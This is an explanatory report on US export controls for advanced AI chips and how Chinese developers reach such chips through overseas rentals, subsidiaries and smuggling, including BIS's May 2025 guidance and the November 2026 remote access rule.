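# Can the United States enforce its limits on training and running Chinese AI models on American chips?

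## What do US export controls cover, and where does rented computing fit?

Export controls require sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The United States has long applied them to products with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 it has also applied them to the chips used to build and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models, to keep the best of those chips from China. Chinese companies have been able to rent the same chips in data centers outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts large-scale renting, but the officials who drafted it had to use terms written for shipping goods.

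### The agency, the statute and the regulations

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which Congress passed in 2018. *Export Control Reform* (2019), the statute as it appears in the U.S. Code, directs the President to control the "export, reexport, and in-country transfer" of items under US jurisdiction, whether by Americans or foreigners. The Commerce Secretary does this on the President's behalf by keeping one list of controlled items and another of threatening foreign persons and end uses, requiring licenses, and demanding information from companies. Officials are to consider the effect on the US economy before imposing controls, and Congress acknowledged that controls on widely available goods generally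 work less well when only one country imposes them.

An "item" in ECRA is a commodity, software or technology, the last of these meaning information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a thing. A server is a commodity, and the drawings for it are technology. Three kinds of event can bring an item under control:

- An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, under the definition in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*. A manufacturer in California that sends a server to Singapore exports it. So, less obviously, does an engineer in Texas who shows controlled chip designs to a foreign colleague across the desk, because BIS counts the release of technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country.
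- A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, as in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.14*, a copy of the regulation. The Singapore buyer trucks the server over the bridge to Malaysia.
- An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user of an item within one foreign country. The Malaysian owner sells the server to another Malaysian firm.

BIS's guidance and its regulation describe an in-country transfer differently. The plain-language *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items*, last updated in October 2015, describes it as a shipment or release from one person to another. Under the regulation, *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*, whose wording dates from June 2016, a change of use is enough. A server can therefore undergo a transfer while staying in its rack under the same owner. BIS based part of the remote access rule on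 this possibility.

An American-made item also stays under the EAR no matter how many times its owners resell it, as BIS tells foreign buyers in the same guidance. A foreign company that ignores the license requirements risks civil penalties or losing access to US exports.

### What makes a license necessary

A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction or set of transactions. Many sales abroad don't need one. Whether a sale does depends on the item, its destination, who will use it and for what purpose, and any one of these can be enough to require a license.

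To determine whether an export needs a license, the seller first checks how the item is classified. BIS sorts sensitive products into numbered classifications, and most consumer goods fall into a residual class called EAR99. AI processors above certain performance levels are in classification 3A090, and computers that contain them are in 4A090 ("advanced chips" from here on covers both). The license requirement also depends on the destination, so the same chip may need a license for Vietnam but not for Japan. If a license is necessary, BIS also sets in advance how it will treat applications, from a presumption of approval through case-by-case review to a presumption of denial, which in practice comes close to a ban.

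A sale can require a license because of the end user, even if the item and destination don't require one. BIS's Entity List names foreign parties, including the Chinese technology company Huawei, that may not receive specified items without a license. For most of them, the restriction covers everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods. A sale can also require a license because of the end use, for instance if the buyer plans to use an ordinary machine in a weapons program. This is called an end-use control.

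BIS ties many end-use controls to the seller's "knowledge", because a server looks the same whatever the buyer intends to do with it. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability as well as actual knowledge, so a seller can't avoid the controls by declining to ask. A seller who encounters a red flag, meaning a sign of a possible violation, must investigate and resolve it, or ask BIS for advice or a license, before proceeding. In an example from BIS (2025), a factory that receives an order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory should suspect that the chip needs a license, whatever the customer claims about its performance.

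Advanced chips are subject to one more test, which matters most for rented computing. BIS requires a license when the chips are for a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The National Law Review (2026) lists the embargoed countries, known as Country Group D:5, as China, Russia, Iran and 19 others. Hong Kong counts as part of China. A company that meets this test is a "covered company". The Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen firm is covered even if all its customers are Singaporean, but a start-up with its headquarters in Singapore and no Chinese parent isn't, even if its founders are Chinese citizens. Unlike the Entity List, the test doesn't come with a list of names, so the seller has to find out where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters.

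### How US rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia, the leading seller of AI processors, designs its chips in California, but TSMC, a contract manufacturer, makes most of them in Taiwan. A finished chip can go from there to a data center in Malaysia without entering the United States.

BIS controls foreign-made chips through the foreign direct product rule. A product from a foreign factory, even one with no American parts, comes under the EAR if it is the "direct product" of certain US technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of such technology or software. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* reproduces the regulatory definition, which limits the term to what results immediately and directly from using the technology or software, and includes processes and services as well as goods. Chip designers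 use American design software, and TSMC's factories use American equipment, so an advanced chip from Taiwan can qualify on either ground. BIS judged it "extremely challenging" to exceed its 2022 performance thresholds without US technology, software or tools.

Jurisdiction under the rule has also depended on where the product is going, and BIS has widened the destinations covered. In October 2022 the rule applied to advanced chips bound for China. BIS extended it in October 2023 to chips going "to or for" covered companies anywhere, and in January 2025 to chips going to any destination. BIS kept this worldwide reach when it threw out most of its January 2025 regulations in November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, called that decision a major development in its own right.

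### Training and inference

An AI model of the kind that answers questions or writes code is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, plus the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Training sets the parameters. The developer starts with more or less random values, feeds in a batch of data, measures how far the model's output is from the target, shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats with the next batch. According to Mondaq, BIS similarly defines training as feeding in large quantities of data while optimization algorithms evaluate the outputs and improve performance. Inference is the use of the finished model. The parameters stay fixed, and the model answers a question one fragment of text at a time.

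A rough calculation with round numbers shows why training takes so many chips. Engineers commonly reckon about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one) of training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data, that makes

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, would need about 475 years. A thousand of them would need just under six months, and four thousand about six weeks, assuming the developer can keep them all busy. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so having them in one place with fast connections between them helps a great deal.

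Answering one query takes far less computation than training, because inference needs only about two operations per parameter for each token. A thousand-token answer from the same model takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or half a second of one chip's time. But the model takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy has to be spread over several chips. A popular service that gave a hundred million of these answers a day would occupy nearly 600 chips around the clock. The real number would be higher, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

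Training a model and running it overlap. In reinforcement learning, now a standard stage of training, the model produces many trial answers and the developer adjusts its parameters based on how those answers score. Much of the computing in that stage is inference, which means running the model. Someone who sees only that the chips are busy may not be able to tell whether a model is being trained or just run.

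### From the 2022 chip controls to the remote access rule

The October 2022 controls required a license to send advanced chips to China, with a presumption of denial. BIS justified them by saying that large AI models could help China design weapons of mass destruction, build autonomous weapons and speed up military planning. The controls accompanied a change in strategy. The US had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in sensitive technologies. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production Of Advanced* quotes National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan as saying, shortly before the controls, that in fields such as advanced chips the US must "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

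A year later, BIS closed some gaps. It added a limit on performance density because it had found that chips just outside the 2022 limits could train models nearly as well, and it worried that buyers would purchase more of the smaller chips instead. It also extended the license requirement to more destinations, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and introduced the headquarters test. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that the test was meant to stop Chinese firms from getting the chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches.

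The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, went much further. BIS would have required a license for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could have bought chips under an exception, China and other embargoed countries would have stayed shut out, and everyone else would have needed a license, an approved status or an exception. One exception would have let each customer buy a yearly quantity that the White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced processors. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but shortly before then the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

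| Date | Measure | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chip controls | BIS requires a license to send advanced chips to China. |
| October 2023 | Headquarters test | BIS requires a license for covered companies wherever they operate. |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | BIS adopts worldwide licensing in three tiers, never enforces it, and rescinds it in November 2026. |
| May 2025 | Policy statement | BIS warns suppliers about chips that train AI models for Chinese companies. |
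| November 2026 | Remote access rule | BIS requires a license where overseas data centers provide covered companies with large amounts of computing power. |

The headquarters test stayed in effect during the eighteen months when the AI Diffusion Rule was on the books but BIS did not enforce it. Exporters could reasonably wonder whether the test had been suspended too. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports BIS's answer that the promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule did not affect the test, because the test came first.

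The United States has also loosened some controls. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the change covers chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and it followed President Trump's announcement that he would allow such sales in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government. Exporters still need a license for these chips.

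### The customer who logs in

All of these measures before November 2026 applied to the transfer of chips. When computing is rented, however, the owner of a data center keeps the machines and sells time on them over a network, an arrangement the industry calls infrastructure as a service. According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as the US tightened its controls, partly because companies there were building data centers to supply computing power to China.

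None of those four countries was among the destinations that needed a license under the October 2023 rules, so an operator there that was not itself a covered company could take delivery without one. Exports to the Gulf did need a license, and licenses for the Middle East usually barred companies from China and other embargoed countries from using the chips, physically or over a network, according to Mondaq. Where no license was needed, the US government could not use one to impose that condition.

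The headquarters test applied to chips "for" a covered company. In 2023, BIS had not said whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company if a Malaysian company owned it and the Chinese company only used its output. An older BIS opinion on cloud computing suggested that it was not. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026), says this question was "less settled" than direct sales.

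Suppose a supplier sends several hundred servers to an operator in Malaysia. Some months later, a developer in Hangzhou opens an account with the operator, uploads its data and code, runs a training job for two months, and downloads the trained model's parameters. The servers are still in Malaysia and the operator still owns them. The developer has used the chips' computing power but has received no chip and, on WilmerHale's description of remote access, no software or technology from the operator. Since the servers arrived, only the developer's data, code and model have crossed a border.

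## How do Chinese developers use American chips they cannot buy?

ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, has leased servers with Nvidia H100 chips in Malaysia since February 2025. It leases them from Aolani Cloud, a company that a group of investors set up in late 2023. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported plans to add about 500 systems from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, with about 36,000 B200 chips, at a likely cost of more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance wanted them for research outside China and for its customers around the world, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Aolani said its customers do not own the chips or have any claim on them.

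*How Much Compute Does China Have*, an April 2026 estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk, counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s. At that ratio, a training run that would take four thousand H100s six weeks could take the Malaysian chips roughly two days. The United States still bars exports of Blackwell chips to China, though it has licensed some sales of the older H200.

Chinese developers have four main routes to American computing power:

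| Route | Who owns the chips | Where they are | Who logs in | Lawful before November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting in a third country | A local or American cloud company | Mostly Malaysia and Indonesia, also Japan and Norway | The Chinese developer or its subsidiary | Apparently, though BIS now disputes this for some data centers |
| Buying through an overseas subsidiary | The Chinese group | Its own data centers abroad | The group's staff and customers | Since October 2023, only with a license |
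| Renting inside the United States | A cloud company | The United States | The Chinese developer or its subsidiary | Yes |
| Smuggling | A Chinese buyer or an intermediary | China | Users in China | No |

### Renting in third countries

Most of what the public knows about this route comes from journalists, often quoting people they don't name. Besides ByteDance's lease from Aolani, they have reported these arrangements:

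- INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science. The Wall Street Journal reported this in November 2025, according to Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*.
- Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company in December 2025 for access to 15,000 B200s, Tan writes.
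- ByteDance rents more than 2,000 B200s in Norway from the British company Nscale, through a Singapore subsidiary called Spring. The evidence here is better, because Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, draws on a company filing.
- Tencent is to use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia. The Financial Times reported this on 1 December 2026 and put Nscale's leases to Chinese customers at about $3 billion in all, according to the news site AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which labels the story a rumor.

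In the largest reported deal, Tencent leased about 100,000 advanced chips from the American company Oracle for five years, the Financial Times reported at the end of September 2026. The chips were in several data centers in Southeast Asia, and the price was around $7 billion, or about $1.60 per chip per hour. On 4 November the newspaper reported that Oracle had cancelled the contract after US officials raised concerns. Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026) reports that officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had also visited the company and asked it to support Chinese chips, so American pressure may not have been the only reason. Neither company confirmed the deal or said which chips it covered. Reuters could not immediately verify the cancellation, according to The Standard's *Oracle abandons US$7 billion Tencent AI deal under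 Trump pressure, FT reports*.

ByteDance and Alibaba kept their own large contracts with American suppliers. Oracle is one of ByteDance's main suppliers in Asia and has several data centers in Malaysia, Infobae reports. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* examined records from Epoch AI, a research group, on overseas data centers with links to Chinese tenants. About 94 percent of the computing power was at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and most of the rest was at an Oracle site on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam.

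Even at these sites, outsiders have to infer who the tenant is. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from an unnamed technology company with "a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk takes this customer to be ByteDance. The operator of a building also may not own the chips in it. In colocation, the operator supplies space, power and cooling for another company's servers. The building, the servers and the account that uses them can therefore belong to three different companies.

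Before November 2026, suppliers had good reason to think these rentals were lawful. Nvidia usually didn't need a license to ship to Malaysia, and ByteDance wasn't on the Entity List, as Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* points out. Nvidia said publicly that the rules were designed to allow such clouds. But according to the National Law Review, BIS now interprets its October 2023 rule as having always required a license where covered companies were the main users of a data center, which it determines with a 50 percent test.

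That reading could cause trouble for suppliers with one dominant Chinese customer. ByteDance's subsidiary Spring accounted for 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, according to Morales, although its share of the computing power in any one data center may differ. In early November 2026, before BIS published its position, Nvidia told its cloud customers to sell at least 51 percent of their capacity to non-Chinese companies.

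### Data centers that belong to Chinese groups

Some Chinese companies have their own data centers abroad. Alibaba's cloud division opened one in Malaysia in the late 2010s to serve local businesses, as The Star's *How Malaysia's data centres became the engine powering China's AI ambitions* (2025) describes. By August 2026 Chinese cloud companies and data center operators were expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026).

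A Chinese group that owns the building can also own the servers, and then it doesn't need an outside cloud company. But the headquarters test of October 2023 applies directly to this arrangement, so a subsidiary could lawfully have bought its chips without a license only before then.

In November 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives disclosed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for licenses for 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without approving or denying them. According to ChinaTalk, approval would have added roughly as much computing power as Chinese companies were already renting abroad.

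Subsidiaries can rent chips as well as buy them. When Spring rents servers in Norway, Nscale still owns them, so the unsettled legal question about renting applies.

### Renting inside the United States

An American cloud company may keep its chips in the United States or abroad. Oracle's servers in Malaysia and Batam are exports, so export rules apply to them. Chips in an Oracle building in Virginia have never left the country, so BIS has no export to license. Tan explains that even selling chips to a foreign company's US subsidiary isn't an export if the subsidiary operates them in the United States. A Chinese developer could therefore lawfully rent chips in the United States before November 2026, and it still can because the remote access rule covers only data centers abroad. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

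It is unclear how much computing power Chinese developers rent in the United States. Tan thinks they "probably" rent some but finds much less information about this than about renting in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what percentage of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none would answer. Tan suggests that Chinese developers have preferred third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. They may accept that risk if Malaysia closes to them, and Tan warned in May 2026 that limiting only foreign data centers would encourage them to rent in the United States.

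### Smuggled chips

Smugglers bring chips into China, where buyers can use them without an outside cloud provider. This has been illegal since the controls first covered those chips. According to The Decoder, The Information reported in late 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was training models on thousands of Blackwell chips that smugglers had taken out of data centers in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center. Free Malaysia Today carried the story as *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

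The same company can both smuggle chips and rent out computing power. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm founded by Alice Huang, rents computing power to Chinese companies, and US authorities are investigating whether it also diverted chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

Outsiders also can't easily tell from a finished model which route its developer used. ChinaTalk reports that Will DePue, formerly of the American developer OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. If he is right, those developers got around the ban on sales, but they could have either rented the chips or bought them from smugglers.

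### How much computing power do Chinese companies rent?

No sound figure exists for how much computing power Chinese firms rent overseas. Cloud companies don't publish one, and *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS was still mapping how Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips overseas in August 2026. Researchers have only estimates in H100-equivalents, which count a chip by its peak speed relative to an H100. The unit leaves out memory, so it undercounts some chips that are good at inference.

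ChinaTalk made the most detailed public estimate of rented computing in April 2026. It listed reported projects, gave each a range of possible sizes, and added a multiplier for undiscovered deals. It then calculated the total many times, using values drawn at random from those ranges. The median was about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The biggest uncertainty was the size of one cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor. The figure also includes clusters that Chinese groups built for themselves abroad, so not all of it is rented.

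ChinaTalk estimated that China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents of chips inside the country, half of them Chinese-made and the rest imported legally or smuggled. Overseas computing would then be a little over a third of the total. A second ChinaTalk writer independently estimated how much computing China's models would need and reached nearly the same total of 2.8 million. This is some evidence for the total, but little evidence for the split between chips in China and chips abroad.

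*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud* (King, 2026) instead estimates upper and lower bounds. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted, among other things, sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out computing, and the capacity that leading American developers use. That left about 9 million that anyone could rent. The lower bound, 670,000, comes from press reports of actual Chinese rentals. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound if those reports are accurate.

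Two later estimates also come out at around a million:

- In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put remote access at 1 million H100-equivalents out of a Chinese total of 4.6 million. Before BIS issued its rule, it expected 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the figures.
- In November 2026 ChinaTalk used a new model and put rentals at about a fifth of all Chinese computing power. Counting only computing suitable for training the most advanced models, it put them at a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. It calls these numbers illustrative.

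ChinaTalk and King may agree partly because both relied on press reports, so both could be missing a large lease that no journalist has found. The share fell from a third to a fifth because the estimates of everything else went up, while the estimates of rented computing barely changed. The drop therefore isn't evidence that Chinese companies are renting less.

Researchers also disagree about whether Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large-scale training. In April ChinaTalk doubted that they could, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems wrong, because the chips in a training cluster have to exchange results quickly with each other, but the developer can be far away. Developers don't even have to send their training data over the network. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025) describes Chinese companies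 carrying theirs to Malaysia on hard drives. Tan also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on chips in Southeast Asia.

The companies' reaction to the remote access rule also suggests that the rented chips matter for training. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, who said that losing all its overseas computing could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year.

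### Why renting and smuggling need different enforcement

Suppose an exporter's paperwork shows 500 servers going to a data center in Johor. If smugglers take 200 of them to China, an inspector can count the remaining 300 and ask where the others went. Serial numbers and customs declarations may help trace them. Researchers can use the same sort of evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on indictments and news reports of diverted or missing chips.

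If a Chinese developer rents the 500 servers instead, the inspector finds all of them in the right building, with the right serial numbers. To find out who is using them, he needs the operator's contracts and usage records. He also needs to know who owns each customer, because a name like Spring (SG) Pte Ltd doesn't reveal a connection to ByteDance. An operator with no Chinese customers when the servers arrive can also sign one a year later, after the inspector has left.

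On the other hand, a rental is easier to stop than a smuggled server, which keeps working in China even if a US court convicts the smuggler. An operator can close a customer's account, and a chip supplier can withhold the next shipment from an operator that refuses. If the Financial Times is right about Oracle and Tencent, US officials kept Tencent from using 100,000 chips without seizing any.

If a Chinese subsidiary tries to buy chips openly, BIS can block the sale by refusing an export license. It can't use that power to stop a Chinese customer from renting chips in a data center inside the United States, because nobody needs an export license to put chips there. But the government may be able to learn more about a customer renting chips in Virginia than about one renting them in Johor, because, as Tan notes, it can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect information from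 American cloud providers about foreigners abroad.

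## What did the Commerce Department warn against in May 2025?

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and published three pieces of guidance. One warned companies everywhere against using certain Chinese AI chips, including three Huawei Ascend models listed in Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). Another was a policy statement about chips that train AI models for Chinese companies. The third advised sellers on preventing smuggling and other diversion. BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), presented the policy statement as a warning about using US chips for "training and inference of Chinese AI models", but the warning in the statement itself is much narrower.

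### Three activities that may need a license

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is two pages long. BIS begins with a finding that access to advanced chips for training AI models "has the potential to enable" weapons of mass destruction and military-intelligence uses in China and other embargoed countries. It then names three activities that may need a license:

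- **Supplying chips.** A seller ships advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for or on behalf of a covered company.
- **Changing the use of chips already delivered.** A provider has had its servers for a year and now puts them to work training models for a covered company. BIS can treat the change as an in-country transfer.
- **Support by a US person.** Someone performs a service, under a contract or as an employee, knowing that it may assist such training. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, so an engineer from Texas who works for a Malaysian cloud company is one.

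BIS attaches a further condition to all three in the sentence above its list. Training for a covered company requires a license only if the supplier also knows that the finished model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

It's unclear how this applies to an ordinary rental. BIS referred to a provider that will "conduct training", but when a developer in Hangzhou rents servers, the developer usually uploads its own code and starts the job itself. For chips already delivered, BIS referred to use "by the transferee", but a renter doesn't receive the chips. BIS presumably meant to include rentals, because its advice on diversion refers to "providing access" to chips for training.

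BIS called the policy statement an update to its earlier advisory opinions. In one of those opinions, BIS had said that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The statement doesn't mention that advice, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still described as widely cited eighteen months later.

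### A commercial chatbot and an intelligence model

The military-intelligence control is in § 744.22 of the EAR. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed services or national guard. For China, BIS names the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department, but other such organizations in China also count. A military-intelligence end use means developing, producing, operating or maintaining munitions and certain other military items to support such an organization. The separate weapons controls cover nuclear, missile, chemical and biological programs.

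Suppose a Hangzhou developer rents a thousand H100s in Johor to train a chatbot for online shoppers. The cloud provider and its chip supplier know the developer is a covered company, but neither has any reason to think the chatbot will serve a weapons program or military intelligence. The policy statement therefore doesn't call for a license, and it wouldn't even if the developer rented 100,000 chips.

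Now suppose the developer uses the same servers to train a model that finds ships in reconnaissance photographs, under a contract with the Intelligence Bureau. A supplier that knows about the contract needs a license before it sends more servers for the project, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. The supplier would still need a license if the servers were also used for commercial work, since § 744.22 applies to items meant "entirely or in part" for such a user.

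Most large language models fall between these examples. A chatbot that answers shoppers' questions can also summarize intercepted messages, and if the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can download it. The fact that military intelligence could use a model doesn't mean the supplier knows it will. BIS would have a better argument if the developer had already sold earlier models to the Intelligence Bureau. Even then, the supplier would be predicting how someone will use a model that may not exist until a year after the servers ship.

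The condition also leaves out a lot of military work. A model that plans supply convoys for the Chinese army serves the military but not necessarily military intelligence, although BIS gave military planning and logistics as reasons for controlling the chips. BIS has a broader rule, *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, but its general prohibition for China applies only to items on a list, and the policy statement doesn't cite it.

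The control on US persons is similarly narrow. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) extended it beyond weapons programs to military intelligence. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed adding military end users, military production and other intelligence agencies. But as of August 2026, eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* still had no general prohibition on supporting the Chinese military.

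In its November 2026 rule, BIS replaced the weapons or intelligence condition with a threshold of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The May 2025 warning is hard to reconcile with BIS's present reading of its October 2023 rule, a reading that National Law Review describes as retroactive. If BIS already believed in May 2025 that the older rule restricted rentals to Chinese companies, the policy statement was an obvious place to tell suppliers, but BIS warned them only about models for weapons and military intelligence. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because the policy statement concerned end-use controls and BIS didn't claim to list every reason a license might be necessary. Still, a supplier reading the statement in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that training a commercial model for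 a Chinese customer was allowed.

### The missing word "inference"

BIS didn't mention inference in the policy statement. Its title refers to chips "Used to Train AI Models", all three activities concern training, and a footnote defines only training. Some law firms nevertheless repeated the press release's broader wording in summaries such as WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) and A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded*.

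The policy statement doesn't identify running a finished Chinese chatbot for ordinary customers as an activity that may need a license, and the press release can't create a license requirement.

The omission makes little legal difference for military intelligence, though, because the control in § 744.22 applies to any item subject to the EAR, whatever computing job it does. A supplier needs a license to ship new servers if it knows the Intelligence Bureau will use them to run its ship-finding model, even if someone else trained the model years ago.

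Some cases are borderline. Reinforcement learning probably counts as training, because the developer uses the model's trial answers to adjust it. Adjusting a finished model with a few thousand examples might not count, since BIS's definition refers to "large quantities of data". A developer could also run one model to write training data for another, which looks like inference, but its purpose is to train the second model.

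### The guidance on diversion

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains 11 new red flags and seven steps for checking customers. Most of the red flags are signs that chips may not go to the destination listed in the paperwork. For example, a customer may give a home address for a large order, or a data center may be unable to confirm that it has enough power and cooling for the servers. These signs could expose a smuggler, but they don't help much with customers who rent chips.

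One red flag does concern renting. It applies when a cloud provider doesn't or can't affirm that its users are headquartered outside China. BIS also suggests that suppliers get written assurance from cloud providers that the providers aren't giving access to advanced chips for training models on behalf of covered companies. This assurance isn't limited to models for weapons or military intelligence, so a provider training only shopping chatbots for Chinese companies couldn't honestly sign it, even though the policy statement wouldn't require a license for that work.

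The guidance could be more restrictive in practice than the license requirement. BIS says that a customer's refusal to give an assurance may be a red flag. A cautious supplier might turn away a provider with Chinese customers rather than investigate what each customer's models are for. But BIS describes the assurances as suggestions, and a supplier can resolve a red flag by finding an innocent explanation.

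BIS also tells suppliers to look more closely at data centers with the infrastructure to run 10 megawatts or more of servers containing advanced chips, because these may be able to provide a large amount of computing for training. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 10 megawatts would run about 7,000 of them. That many could finish the training run in the earlier example in about three and a half weeks, compared with six weeks for 4,000 H100s. Reaching 10 megawatts doesn't in itself mean a data center needs a license, and the other checks still apply to data centers below that level.

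Other steps include checking whether the customer was incorporated after October 2022, finding out who owns it, and visiting the data center or using an independent auditor. BIS recommends these especially for countries outside Country Group A:1, which includes Japan and Norway but not Malaysia or Indonesia. Aolani, which leases Nvidia servers to ByteDance in Malaysia, would have stood out on both location and age, since investors set it up in late 2023. Neither fact would prove wrongdoing, and any new cloud company would stand out on age.

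### How guidance can help to prove knowledge

None of these documents is a regulation, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* called the guidance "largely a restatement of existing policy". To penalize a supplier, BIS would have to prove that the supplier broke one of the underlying rules, such as § 744.22. The guidance helps BIS because whether a supplier broke those rules depends on what it knew.

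Since 1996, the EAR's definition of knowledge has included awareness of a high probability, as a series of articles on New York University's compliance blog explains. The definition quoted there says this awareness can be inferred from a person's "conscious disregard" or "willful avoidance" of facts. Suppose a cloud provider refuses to tell its chip supplier where its users are headquartered, and the supplier ships the servers anyway. Before May 2025, the supplier might have argued that it didn't realize the refusal mattered. Now BIS can point to a published red flag that describes this situation.

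Several law firms expected BIS to use the documents in this way. WilmerHale wrote that the documents "confer 'knowledge' on the exporter community", and reported that a senior BIS official wanted larger penalties where red flags were present. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025) advised chip makers to expect cases based on the high-probability standard. Gibson Dunn thought the guidance raised expectations for both cloud providers and their suppliers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way Law Firms Say* (2025).

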